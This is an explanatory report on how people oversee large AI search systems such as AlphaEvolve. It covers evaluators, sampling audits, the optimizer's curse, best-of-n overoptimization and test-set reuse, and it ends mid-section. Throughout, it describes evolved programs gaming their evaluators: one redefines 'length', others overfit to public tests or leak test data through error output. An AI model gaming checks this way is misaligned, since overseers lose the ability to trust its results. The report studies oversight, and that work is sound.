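# How people oversee AI systems whose searches are too large to examine

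## What does it mean to oversee a system that searches?

Some artificial intelligence systems search for answers by generating many candidates, scoring each one, and using the scores to decide what to try next. The candidates may be computer programs, statistical models, proofs or research plans. Automated machine learning (AutoML), an older kind of search system, looks for the models, settings and data-processing steps that suit a given dataset. In a newer kind, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a large language model writes the candidates, usually as programs. One run can produce tens of thousands of programs, far more than the people who started it will read.

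The usual idea of human oversight comes from settings unlike search. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its examples include mammograms, exam grades and police custody decisions. In those cases each output affects somebody, and a person could at least in principle look at every one. In a search, nearly every output is a discarded attempt that affects nobody. EDPS also warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the outcome, so it matters what a person can do to a search and when.

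### The parts of a search system

Circle packing is a convenient example because the whole problem fits in a few lines. Take a square with sides of length 1 and place 26 circles in it, of whatever sizes, so that no circle crosses the edge, no two overlap, and the sum of the radii is as large as possible. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the conditions are:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, for every circle

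(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)², for every pair of circles

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built a search system for this problem with about 400 lines of Python that ran overnight on a home computer. He gave it twelve versions of the task, with between 26 and 114 circles. Even this small system has the four parts that every search system needs: a search space, a generator, an evaluator and a selection rule.

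The search space is the set of all candidates that the system can produce. In Sander's system, as in AlphaEvolve, the candidates are programs that construct arrangements of circles, rather than the arrangements themselves, each of which is a list of 78 numbers. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give two reasons for searching among programs. The first is that elegant mathematical objects often have short descriptions as code, while the countless messy near-solutions do not, so searching among programs favours structured objects. The second is that a program can do some searching of its own. Georgiev and colleagues typically give each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and score it by the best object it finds, so one slow call to a language model can start a fast computation over millions of arrangements. For example, a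 packing program printed in *EvoAlloc* (2026) starts from five different layouts, shifts the centres of each in up to 35,000 small steps, and then works out the largest radii that the centres allow, all without anyone reading the intermediate layouts.

The generator proposes new candidates. Sander used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, and gave it the problem description, the code of the best program so far, a scoreboard, and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. The model returned one idea and one complete new program. A generator can propose candidates from only a small part of the search space. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two families of packing programs. Some hard-code the circles in rows of 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4 with a fixed radius. Others use such a layout only as a first guess, which a numerical optimiser then improves, and these come close to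 the best known score. In one run the model wrote only hard-coded rows for 437 generations, although it could have written programs from the better family from the start.

The evaluator scores each candidate. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses about the simplest evaluator possible, which returns the sum of the circles' radii if the packing is valid and zero otherwise. Even here, someone has to decide what "valid" means. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the check in OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, accepts errors of up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's check accepts no overlap at all. The looser check proved harmless in the main run of *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), where shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the winning packing exact and lowered its total from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284. But the leading results for 26 circles now differ only in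 the fourth decimal place, so a somewhat looser tolerance could have changed who held the record.

Finally, the selection rule determines which candidates shape the next round. Sander kept only the best program so far, and replaced it when a new program had a higher total over all twelve tasks. He discarded new programs that didn't beat it, but saved the best packing found for each number of circles. Other systems keep a population of programs. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a database holds earlier packing programs, and a program's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score.

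Sander's system beat ten records in Packomania, a public database of packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%, for $27.72 in model costs. But his log shows that the simple seed program the run began with had already beaten all ten records before the language model proposed anything. Going by his totals, the choice of seed accounts for roughly three quarters of the improvement over the old records and the search for the rest, so crediting the search alone would miss the larger contribution. This is one run in a single-author preprint, and the old records for these sizes may have been weak.

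### What kind of evaluator is it?

How far people can rely on the winner of a search depends heavily on the evaluator, and evaluators come in three kinds.

An exact evaluator settles the question it is given. The standard example is a proof checker such as Lean, which uses a small program to verify a formal proof step by step. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe a division of labour where AI explores and conjectures while Lean confirms. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system derived a proof that it works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The packing check with zero tolerance is also close to exact about validity and the size of the sum, but it cannot establish that no better packing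 exists.

A proxy evaluator's score stands in for something else that people care about. A benchmark score is the usual example, since people want a program that performs well in general but measure it on a particular set of tests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that search systems had evolved for programming contests using public test scores, and re-scored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that the public gains did not carry over. On one problem, the program from OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while the program from ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but a rising public score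 was not enough to show that a program had improved on the private tests.

The remaining kind is human judgement. Nobody can write a test for whether a research plan is worth a year's work, or whether a construction contains a new idea. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 11 mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, points out that programs are easier to validate automatically than hypotheses in ordinary language, so people have to do more of the validation when a system produces hypotheses. People evaluate slowly, and the system can influence their judgement. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly.

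Many projects combine automated checks with human judgment. In circle packing, for example, an exact check can run thousands of times during the search, and a person decides at the end whether the best packing found is interesting.

A search keeps any candidate with a high score, even if the score comes from a flaw in the evaluator. Reward hacking is gaining a high score through a flaw in the evaluator or the specification without achieving what people intended. Suppose a packing evaluator didn't check whether circles overlap. A program could then center all 26 circles in the square, each with radius 0.5, for a total of 13, about five times the record. Real cases can be harder to foresee. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The researchers call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve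 experiments.

Some invalid candidates are ordinary mistakes rather than hacks. In *SpecEvo* (2026), which packs 21 circles into a rectangle, many rejected programs had inflated the radii or rescaled a finished layout and returned it without rechecking the distances. The evaluator caught the overlaps, so these programs gained nothing and count as mistakes. Sander relied on a verifier that shared no code with the programs it checked, and he holds that this prevents gaming. It does prevent one kind of gaming, but any candidate could still exploit a mistake in the verifier itself.

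### Where a person can act

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists the positions a supervisor may occupy, including setting the goal, approving a plan, monitoring, intervening, and inspecting the final product. It also notes that each position comes with different information. For example, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. For a search system, the positions fall into three periods.

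People write the specification, which is everything they fix before the run. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, users of AlphaEvolve supply a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The specification also includes tools, permitted changes and budget. Sander, for example, allowed 120 seconds per task, 40 rounds and $30. Some of these choices determine what information the search can access. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let an agent run its own experiments between official evaluations, but kept the evaluator and its hidden test cases out of the agent's working directory. They also withheld most error output, because a program could use it to pass back information about the test data.

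People can watch, redirect or stop a search while it runs. Stopping at the right time can save money. In Sander's run, the first five rounds of proposals cost $4.96 and raised the total score by 0.57, while the next nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02. He later calculated that an automatic rule for detecting such a plateau would have ended the run after the ninth round and saved half the money, at almost no loss. A decision that a person watching might have made can therefore be written into the specification, if somebody thinks of it beforehand.

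After the run, people check the results, accept or reject them, and decide whether to release them. For example, Sander verified his packings and submitted them to Packomania, whose maintainer, Eckard Specht, accepted them.

These periods repeat. Bäuerle and colleagues separate an inner loop, the automated cycle of generating and scoring, from an outer loop, the slower cycle in which a person sets the problem, reads the results and sets the problem again. Their 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, an average of about 200 each. They did a lot of work, almost all of it outside the inner loop.

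A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" if they approve each step of a process before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself while they watch and may intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two more precisely by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no output can then take effect; they are on the loop, and work as a switch, if the output takes effect anyway. A compulsory signature is therefore a gate, even if signing has become routine.

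Baum and Laux note that a person's role in oversight depends on the process in question, and in a search the same person usually has several roles. Sander was not in the loop for any single candidate, because his programs replaced one another without his approval. Someone watching the scoreboard and able to stop the search would have been on the loop. Sander was in the loop for publication if nothing went to Packomania unless he sent it. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form of being on the loop, in which a person sets limits before the system operates and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. This describes a specification inside an outer loop quite well. They suggest that this form may remain workable where a system is too fast and too large for people to react to individual outputs. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it.

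### How much there is to read

If a run produces 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each, a reviewer has 20 million lines to read. At 500 lines an hour, that takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years of 2,000 hours. The reading speed is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Advice on the software site CMCrossroads, based on a large study of code reviews, gives 500 lines an hour as the limit for a reviewer who wants to find defects. A presentation in the archive of NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, puts the efficient rate at about 200, at which the reading would take 50 years. Bäuerle and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve experiments with many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so a run of this size is not extreme. Even approving the 20,000 programs without reading them, at one minute each, would take about eight working weeks.

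An overseer could skip the failures and read only the winning program and its ancestors. Pelleriti and colleagues traced winning programs back through their parents to the starting program and found a median of four steps for the contest problems and six for the mathematical ones. Most of the rest of the search went into dead branches. At the assumed speed, a person could read half a dozen programs of 1,000 lines in 12 hours. The runs in the study lasted only 100 rounds, though, and longer runs may have longer chains. Reading the ancestors also doesn't show the alternatives that the search dropped, and a flawed evaluator would have chosen the ancestors by the same flawed score as the winner.

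Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing AI agents is becoming less about issuing commands and more about allocating attention. A person can attend to only a small part of a large search. They might focus on the problem statement, the starting program, the evaluator, when to stop, or a few finished results, and these are unlikely to matter equally. The question is which human choices still govern the result when people read almost none of the candidates.

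## Why can people not simply inspect what the search produces?

An overseer who can't read 20,000 programs could read a sample of them, as a factory inspector tests only some of the items in a batch. The sample would give good information about the run as a whole but much less about the winning program, because the search didn't pick the winner at random.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a share p of the candidates is faulty, and that an inspector who reads a faulty candidate recognises the fault with probability r. Inspecting one randomly chosen candidate then reveals a fault with probability pr, and reveals nothing with probability 1 − pr. If the inspections are independent, all n of them reveal nothing with probability (1 − pr)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one fault is therefore:

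1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

| Share faulty (p) | Recognition (r) | Chance that 200 inspections find a fault | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 87% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 63% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10% | 5,990 |

Common faults are easy to find this way, and rare ones are expensive. At two hours per program, the rate assumed earlier, 299 inspections take about 15 working weeks and 2,995 take three working years. (The formula treats the sample as a small part of the run. For the largest samples in the table, the true number is somewhat lower.)

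The recognition rate r is an average over all kinds of fault, so it can hide a kind that an inspector never recognizes. For example, an inspector might always notice overlapping circles but never notice a program that redefines "length", like the one an AlphaEvolve user described. For that second fault r is zero, so the inspector will not find it however many times they look.

Finding no faults in a sample also leaves room for many in the full run. Suppose an inspector who recognises every fault reads 300 programs and finds none. If the fault rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/n when the number of programs read, n, is reasonably large. In a run of 20,000 programs,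 1% is 200 faulty programs. If the inspector recognises only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 2%, or 400 programs.

In a search, 200 faulty programs may not matter at all, as long as none of them wins.

### The winner is not a random candidate

Suppose 20 of the 20,000 candidate programs (0.1%) exploit a flaw in the evaluator and outscore all the others. An auditor who recognizes every exploit they read has an 18% chance of finding one in a random sample of 200 programs, as the table shows. The search still selects an exploit, because the exploits score highest. Even if each program instead had an independent 0.1% chance of being an exploit, the chance of a run without any would be about two in a billion.

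In the other 82% of cases, the auditor finds nothing and concludes by the rule of three that fewer than 1.5% of the programs are faulty. This is correct, since the true figure is 0.1%, but it doesn't show whether the winning program is faulty. One exploit among the 20,000 would be enough to win, and the sample would include it only 1% of the time.

Auditing a sample therefore shows how common a fault is among everything the search generated, while inspecting the winner shows whether the result people are about to use is sound. In this example, a single inspection would reveal that the winner is an exploit, but not that the next 19 programs are exploits too. An overseer who rejected the winner would have to go down to 21st place to find one that isn't an exploit.

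Real searches are less tidy than this example, and most of the differences make inspection harder. When high-scoring programs become parents, an exploit can spread to their descendants, so a sample from the first half of a run may not represent the second half. The winner may also be harder to judge than a typical faulty program. If the inspector looks for the same things that the evaluator checks, any exploits in the top-scoring programs will be ones that both miss.

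### Why the best score is usually too high

Picking the highest-scoring candidate misleads people about its quality even when no candidate exploits the evaluator and the evaluator is right on average. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error. The winner is usually both good and lucky in its error, so its score tends to overstate its quality. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

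The size of the effect follows from a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

Here V stands for variance, a measure of spread. Suppose quality averages 50 points, the errors average zero, and both have a standard deviation of 5. The fraction is then one half, so a candidate's expected quality is only half as far above average as its score. The best of 100 candidates would score about 68 and have a true quality of about 59. The best of 20,000 would score about 78 and have a true quality of about 64. The longer search found a better candidate, but its score overstated the candidate's quality by 14 points rather than 9.

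Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually falls while the score continues to rise. Random error alone can't explain this. If it were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, so people could discount the winning score and otherwise let the search run.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018. Gao and colleagues apply these to reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Selecting on random error, as above, is the "regressional" form. In the "extremal" form, selection pushes candidates into a range where the score no longer tracks quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data used to train the reward model, but stop being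 better beyond a certain length. In the "causal" form, the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In the "adversarial" form, systems manipulate the measure.

The distinction matters for oversight because the remedies differ. Averaging several scores for each candidate reduces random error but does not correct a score that is wrong in the same way every time. It is also hard to tell from the outside which mechanism is operating. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions that each diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism itself, not just symptoms such as a rising score with falling quality.

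### How far a search can push an imperfect score

The simplest possible search is best-of-n: generate n candidates independently, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. Because it is so simple, researchers can calculate how strongly it selects. They usually measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the selected outputs have the same distribution as the generator's ordinary outputs and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n, the standard formula is:

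KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking each candidate by its percentile u among all the candidates the generator might produce. For a random candidate, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over these best candidates, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates, 8.9 for 20,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, and each doubling of the search adds only about 0.7.

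*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper limit on the divergence and not always its exact value. Its counterexample is a generator with just two equally likely outputs. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.7, however many times the generator runs, but the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice. A search that keeps returning to the same few programs is therefore choosing among far fewer distinct programs than its candidate count suggests.

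Gao and colleagues used this measure to find out what happens when selection acts on an imperfect score. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, the proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick. As n grew, the gold score rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed:

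R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and then declines gradually. The researchers chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. If quality peaked at 100 answers, the formula implies that choosing from 20,000 would still give about two thirds of the gain from choosing from 100. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline gentler.

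This experiment has become the reference point for later work, but it has limits. The gold model isn't a person, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people label as good and what they want. The language models were from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for more capable systems.

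Researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for training methods that use no separate reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

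Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the best-of-n choice changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the point where a rise becomes a fall the hacking threshold. Their method for finding it needs a set of candidates with both proxy scores and true scores, so someone still has to judge some candidates properly. A person's time may be better spent on that than on reading a random sample for faults, because it shows how large the search can get before the evaluator's choices get worse.

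*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how the greatest achievable improvement depends on the amount of human feedback behind the score. The improvement grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence that people allow. Once K passes roughly ln M, more selection brings no further improvement and risks making the result worse. More feedback raises this limit very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. In a test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, the predicted curve fitted well. For the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The preferences in this test again came from a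 model, not people.

Several groups have tried to change the selection rule so that a larger search does no harm. One approach is to choose at random among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores, so that one overestimated score doesn't decide the outcome. In the robot-control study this helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success. Another approach lowers the scores of unusual candidates, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with a correction of this kind, results keep improving as N grows, whereas results from ordinary best-of-N improve and then decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version whose performance provably doesn't decline as N grows. However, lowering the scores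 of unusual candidates may also rule out good new ideas, which are often what people run a search to find.

These results don't directly apply to systems like AlphaEvolve, in which each round builds on the last. Gao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which changes the generator step by step, and found that it moved much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. An evolutionary search might do the same, so the best-of-n formula is a poor guide to how strongly such a search optimizes against its evaluator. Where the evaluator is exact, as in circle packing with zero tolerance, a bad packing can't get a high score however long the search runs.

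### Using the same test data again and again

A benchmark score is only an estimate of how a candidate would do on new items. Say there are t test items, drawn at random, and a candidate's score is the share it gets right. If k candidates exist before anyone looks at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε:

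P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²t)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2t)). With 1,000 test items, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate and 8.0 points for 10,000, so it less than doubles. About 3,500 items would bring the margin for 10,000 candidates back to 4.3 points.

In a search, however, later candidates depend on earlier scores, and therefore on the test data, so the inequality no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be, using pure noise. The experiment had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets,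 then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. Its accuracy was above 63% on both the training data and the held-out data. The held-out data were no longer a fair test of the classifier because the analyst had used them to choose its attributes.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that score submitted predictions on a public leaderboard. A participant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set that is kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final entry scores well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. With k submissions and t test items, its false advantage grows as √(k/t), much faster than the √(ln k/t) that applies to candidates fixed in advance. A search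 that breeds new candidates from its high scorers also accumulates small advantages on one set of test items, even though it isn't designed as an attack.

Both groups respond by limiting what the search can learn from the test. Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, lets the analyst use the training data freely but controls access to the held-out data. When the analyst submits a candidate, Thresholdout compares its average result on the two sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns little more than that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the pure-noise experiment, this prevented overfitting to the held-out data. In theory, the number of candidates it can check grows exponentially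 with the size of the held-out set, but the number of overfitted candidates it can tolerate grows only with the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. A search that produces many overfitted candidates could therefore use up the budget quickly.

Blum and Hardt propose a simpler rule, the Ladder. It reveals a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve only about a hundred times between 0% and 100%, which limits how much the scores can reveal about the test data. The drawback is that the scores no longer show which failed submissions came close.

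The formal guarantees are weak for test sets of ordinary size. Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 38 points for 1,000 items and 10,000 submissions, even with the most favourable margin. The theorem for Thresholdout would require more than eight million held-out items to check 10,000 candidates to within five points at 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures, and both methods did much better in experiments. Reusing a test set isn't always harmful. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting under the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who use a test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following something like the Ladder rule.

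Running several searches against one test set weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so ten searches that each receive their own feedback would need about ten times as many test items as one search.

The safest option is a second test set that the search never uses and that people use only once, to check the winner. With 1,000 items, this brings the margin back to 4.3 points. But the test becomes less reliable if people reuse it across experiments. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve ran an average of 200 experiments each. Someone who ran that many and checked every winner on the same final set would have a margin of at least 6.7 points. If earlier results influenced later experiments, no margin would be guaranteed. New items also protect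 only against lucky scores on particular items. If the scoring code has a flaw, an exploit will score just as well on new items as on the old ones.

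## What did automated machine learning teach about human guidance?

Some early search systems used a person as the evaluator. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program produces a small batch of images, melodies or designs, a person rates each one, and the program combines the favourites to make the next batch. This works for goals that nobody can turn into a formula, such as an attractive logo. Hideyuki Takagi's survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) treated the rater's fatigue as the method's main problem. Fatigue usually limited a run to 10 or 20 generations. Twenty generations of 20 candidates need 400 ratings, and a run of 20,000 programs would need 50 times as many.

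One remedy is to collect a limited number of judgements, train a model to predict them, and let the model score everything else. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how far this could go in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip of each pair. From these choices, a reward model learned to give every moment a number, such that the clip with the higher total was the one people were likely to pick:

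P(people prefer A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the totals for the two clips. If A's total is higher by 2, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time.

With 700 comparisons, the system came close to matching ordinary training on the true score in a set of simulated robot tasks. On Atari games, it used about 5,500 comparisons and the results were more mixed. It also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

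The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies became extremely long. A learned score can also fail under heavy selection, as Gao and colleagues found with their reward models.

AutoML started with an easier problem, because a computer can measure how often a model's predictions are wrong, so no person has to rate the candidates. Its researchers have therefore studied whether people can help a search that is already scored automatically, by suggesting where to look, changing the search's limits partway through, or choosing among the results.

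### How Bayesian optimisation chooses its next trial

An AutoML system looks for the learning algorithm a and the settings λ that minimise E(a, λ), the trained model's error on examples it didn't train on. The settings, or hyperparameters, are choices made before training, such as how many decision trees to combine or how large a step to take at each update (the learning rate). Each combination the system tries requires training a model. *ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical search at 100 to 400 models.

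With so few trials, it pays to choose each one carefully. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a cheap statistical model to the expensive score. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, describe the standard procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Run a few initial trials and record their errors.
2. Fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untried setting x, it gives a predicted error m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the trials already run and large far from them.
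3. Calculate how promising each untried setting is, and pick the most promising one.
4. Run that trial, add the result to the data, and return to step 2. When the budget runs out, keep the best setting found.

The most common measure of promise is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a trial would beat f*, the lowest error so far, counting a trial that doesn't beat it as zero:

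EI(x) = s(x) · [Z·Φ(Z) + φ(Z)], where Z = (f* − m(x)) / s(x)

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. The model predicts an error of 9.5% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 11% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 0.76 for B. The search tries B next, despite its higher predicted error, because B has a better chance of a large gain.

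### How an expert's belief enters, and fades

People who regularly train models often know roughly where the good settings are. Many users of Adam, a popular training method, know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001. Standard Bayesian optimisation has no good way to use such knowledge, and Hvarfner and colleagues think this is one reason researchers avoid it. They cite a survey of two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, in which manual search was the most common way to choose settings and Bayesian optimisation accounted for less than 7% of the tuning.

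The simplest way to use a belief is to narrow the search space, for example by allowing only learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.002. If the best rate lies outside that range, the search will never find it. πBO is gentler. The expert expresses the belief as a probability distribution π(x) over where the best setting lies, and the search multiplies the usual criterion by a power of it:

next trial = the x that maximises EI(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

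Here n is the number of the trial, and the expert sets β to show how confident they are. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so the belief gradually stops mattering.

Say β is 10 and the expert thinks A is ten times as likely as B to be the best setting. The belief then favours A over B by a factor of 10^(10/n):

| Trial | Weight of A relative to B |
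|---|---|
| 5 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.26 to 1 |

With the expected improvements from the example above, the search would choose A at trial 10, by 5.4 to 0.76, but B at trial 100, by 0.76 to 0.68. The switch comes at trial 68. (In a real run the expected improvements change after every trial. Holding them fixed isolates the effect of the belief.)

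A wrong belief therefore fades, but the search may end first. Hvarfner and colleagues report that deep learning experiments typically involve fewer than 50 full training runs, so the search in this example would end before switching to B. With β = 2, the switch would come at trial 14. The expert also has to give every setting a nonzero probability. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so giving a setting zero probability has the same effect as deleting it from the search space.

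Hvarfner and colleagues proved that πBO converges at the same rate as ordinary Bayesian optimisation whatever the expert believes, provided that the score varies smoothly enough with the settings. This guarantee protects against bad beliefs only in the long run. In tests on one deep learning task with a helpful belief, πBO reached the target accuracy 12.5 times faster than leading alternatives.

The same caution applies to other "no-harm" guarantees. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) presents a method in which an expert's preferences lose influence as the trials go on. The search eventually does at least as well as standard Bayesian optimisation, even if the preferences are deliberately misleading, but this can take a long time if each trial is a fusion experiment.

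*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Wenjie Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an expert accepts or rejects proposed trials. The method adjusts the expert's influence according to the results rather than on a fixed schedule. A no-harm guarantee limits how much bad advice can slow the search. Even if the expert is adversarial, the rate of convergence is no worse than without advice. Under a handover guarantee, the total number of expert judgements grows more slowly than the number of trials. If it grew as the square root, for instance, 100 times as many trials would need only 10 times as many judgements. The expert might judge several proposals per trial at the start and almost none later, which addresses the fatigue that limited interactive evolution. Both guarantees assume that the score, and the expert's tendency to accept, vary smoothly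 across the search space. Neither ensures that a particular short run will go better with the expert than without.

Many experts would struggle to write down a probability distribution, so some methods use easier questions. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) uses comparisons between pairs, much as Christiano and colleagues did, to build a model of the expert's judgement before the search begins. In its simulations, 100 comparisons were enough. In a test with real people, participants couldn't memorise a whole function but could grasp its overall shape, and their answers made the search clearly faster. This is direct evidence that human knowledge can improve a search, though the tasks were artificial.

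*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) describes a method in which an expert chooses among several proposed trials. Its tests used simulated experts, so they show how the method performs with good or bad advice but not how good real experts' advice is. The paper also mentions a 2023 study of semiconductor manufacturing in which human experts sped up the search, particularly during early exploration. A tutorial, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), suggests that experts could step in at every trial, or only when the model is very uncertain or several candidates look equally good.

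### Changing a search partway through

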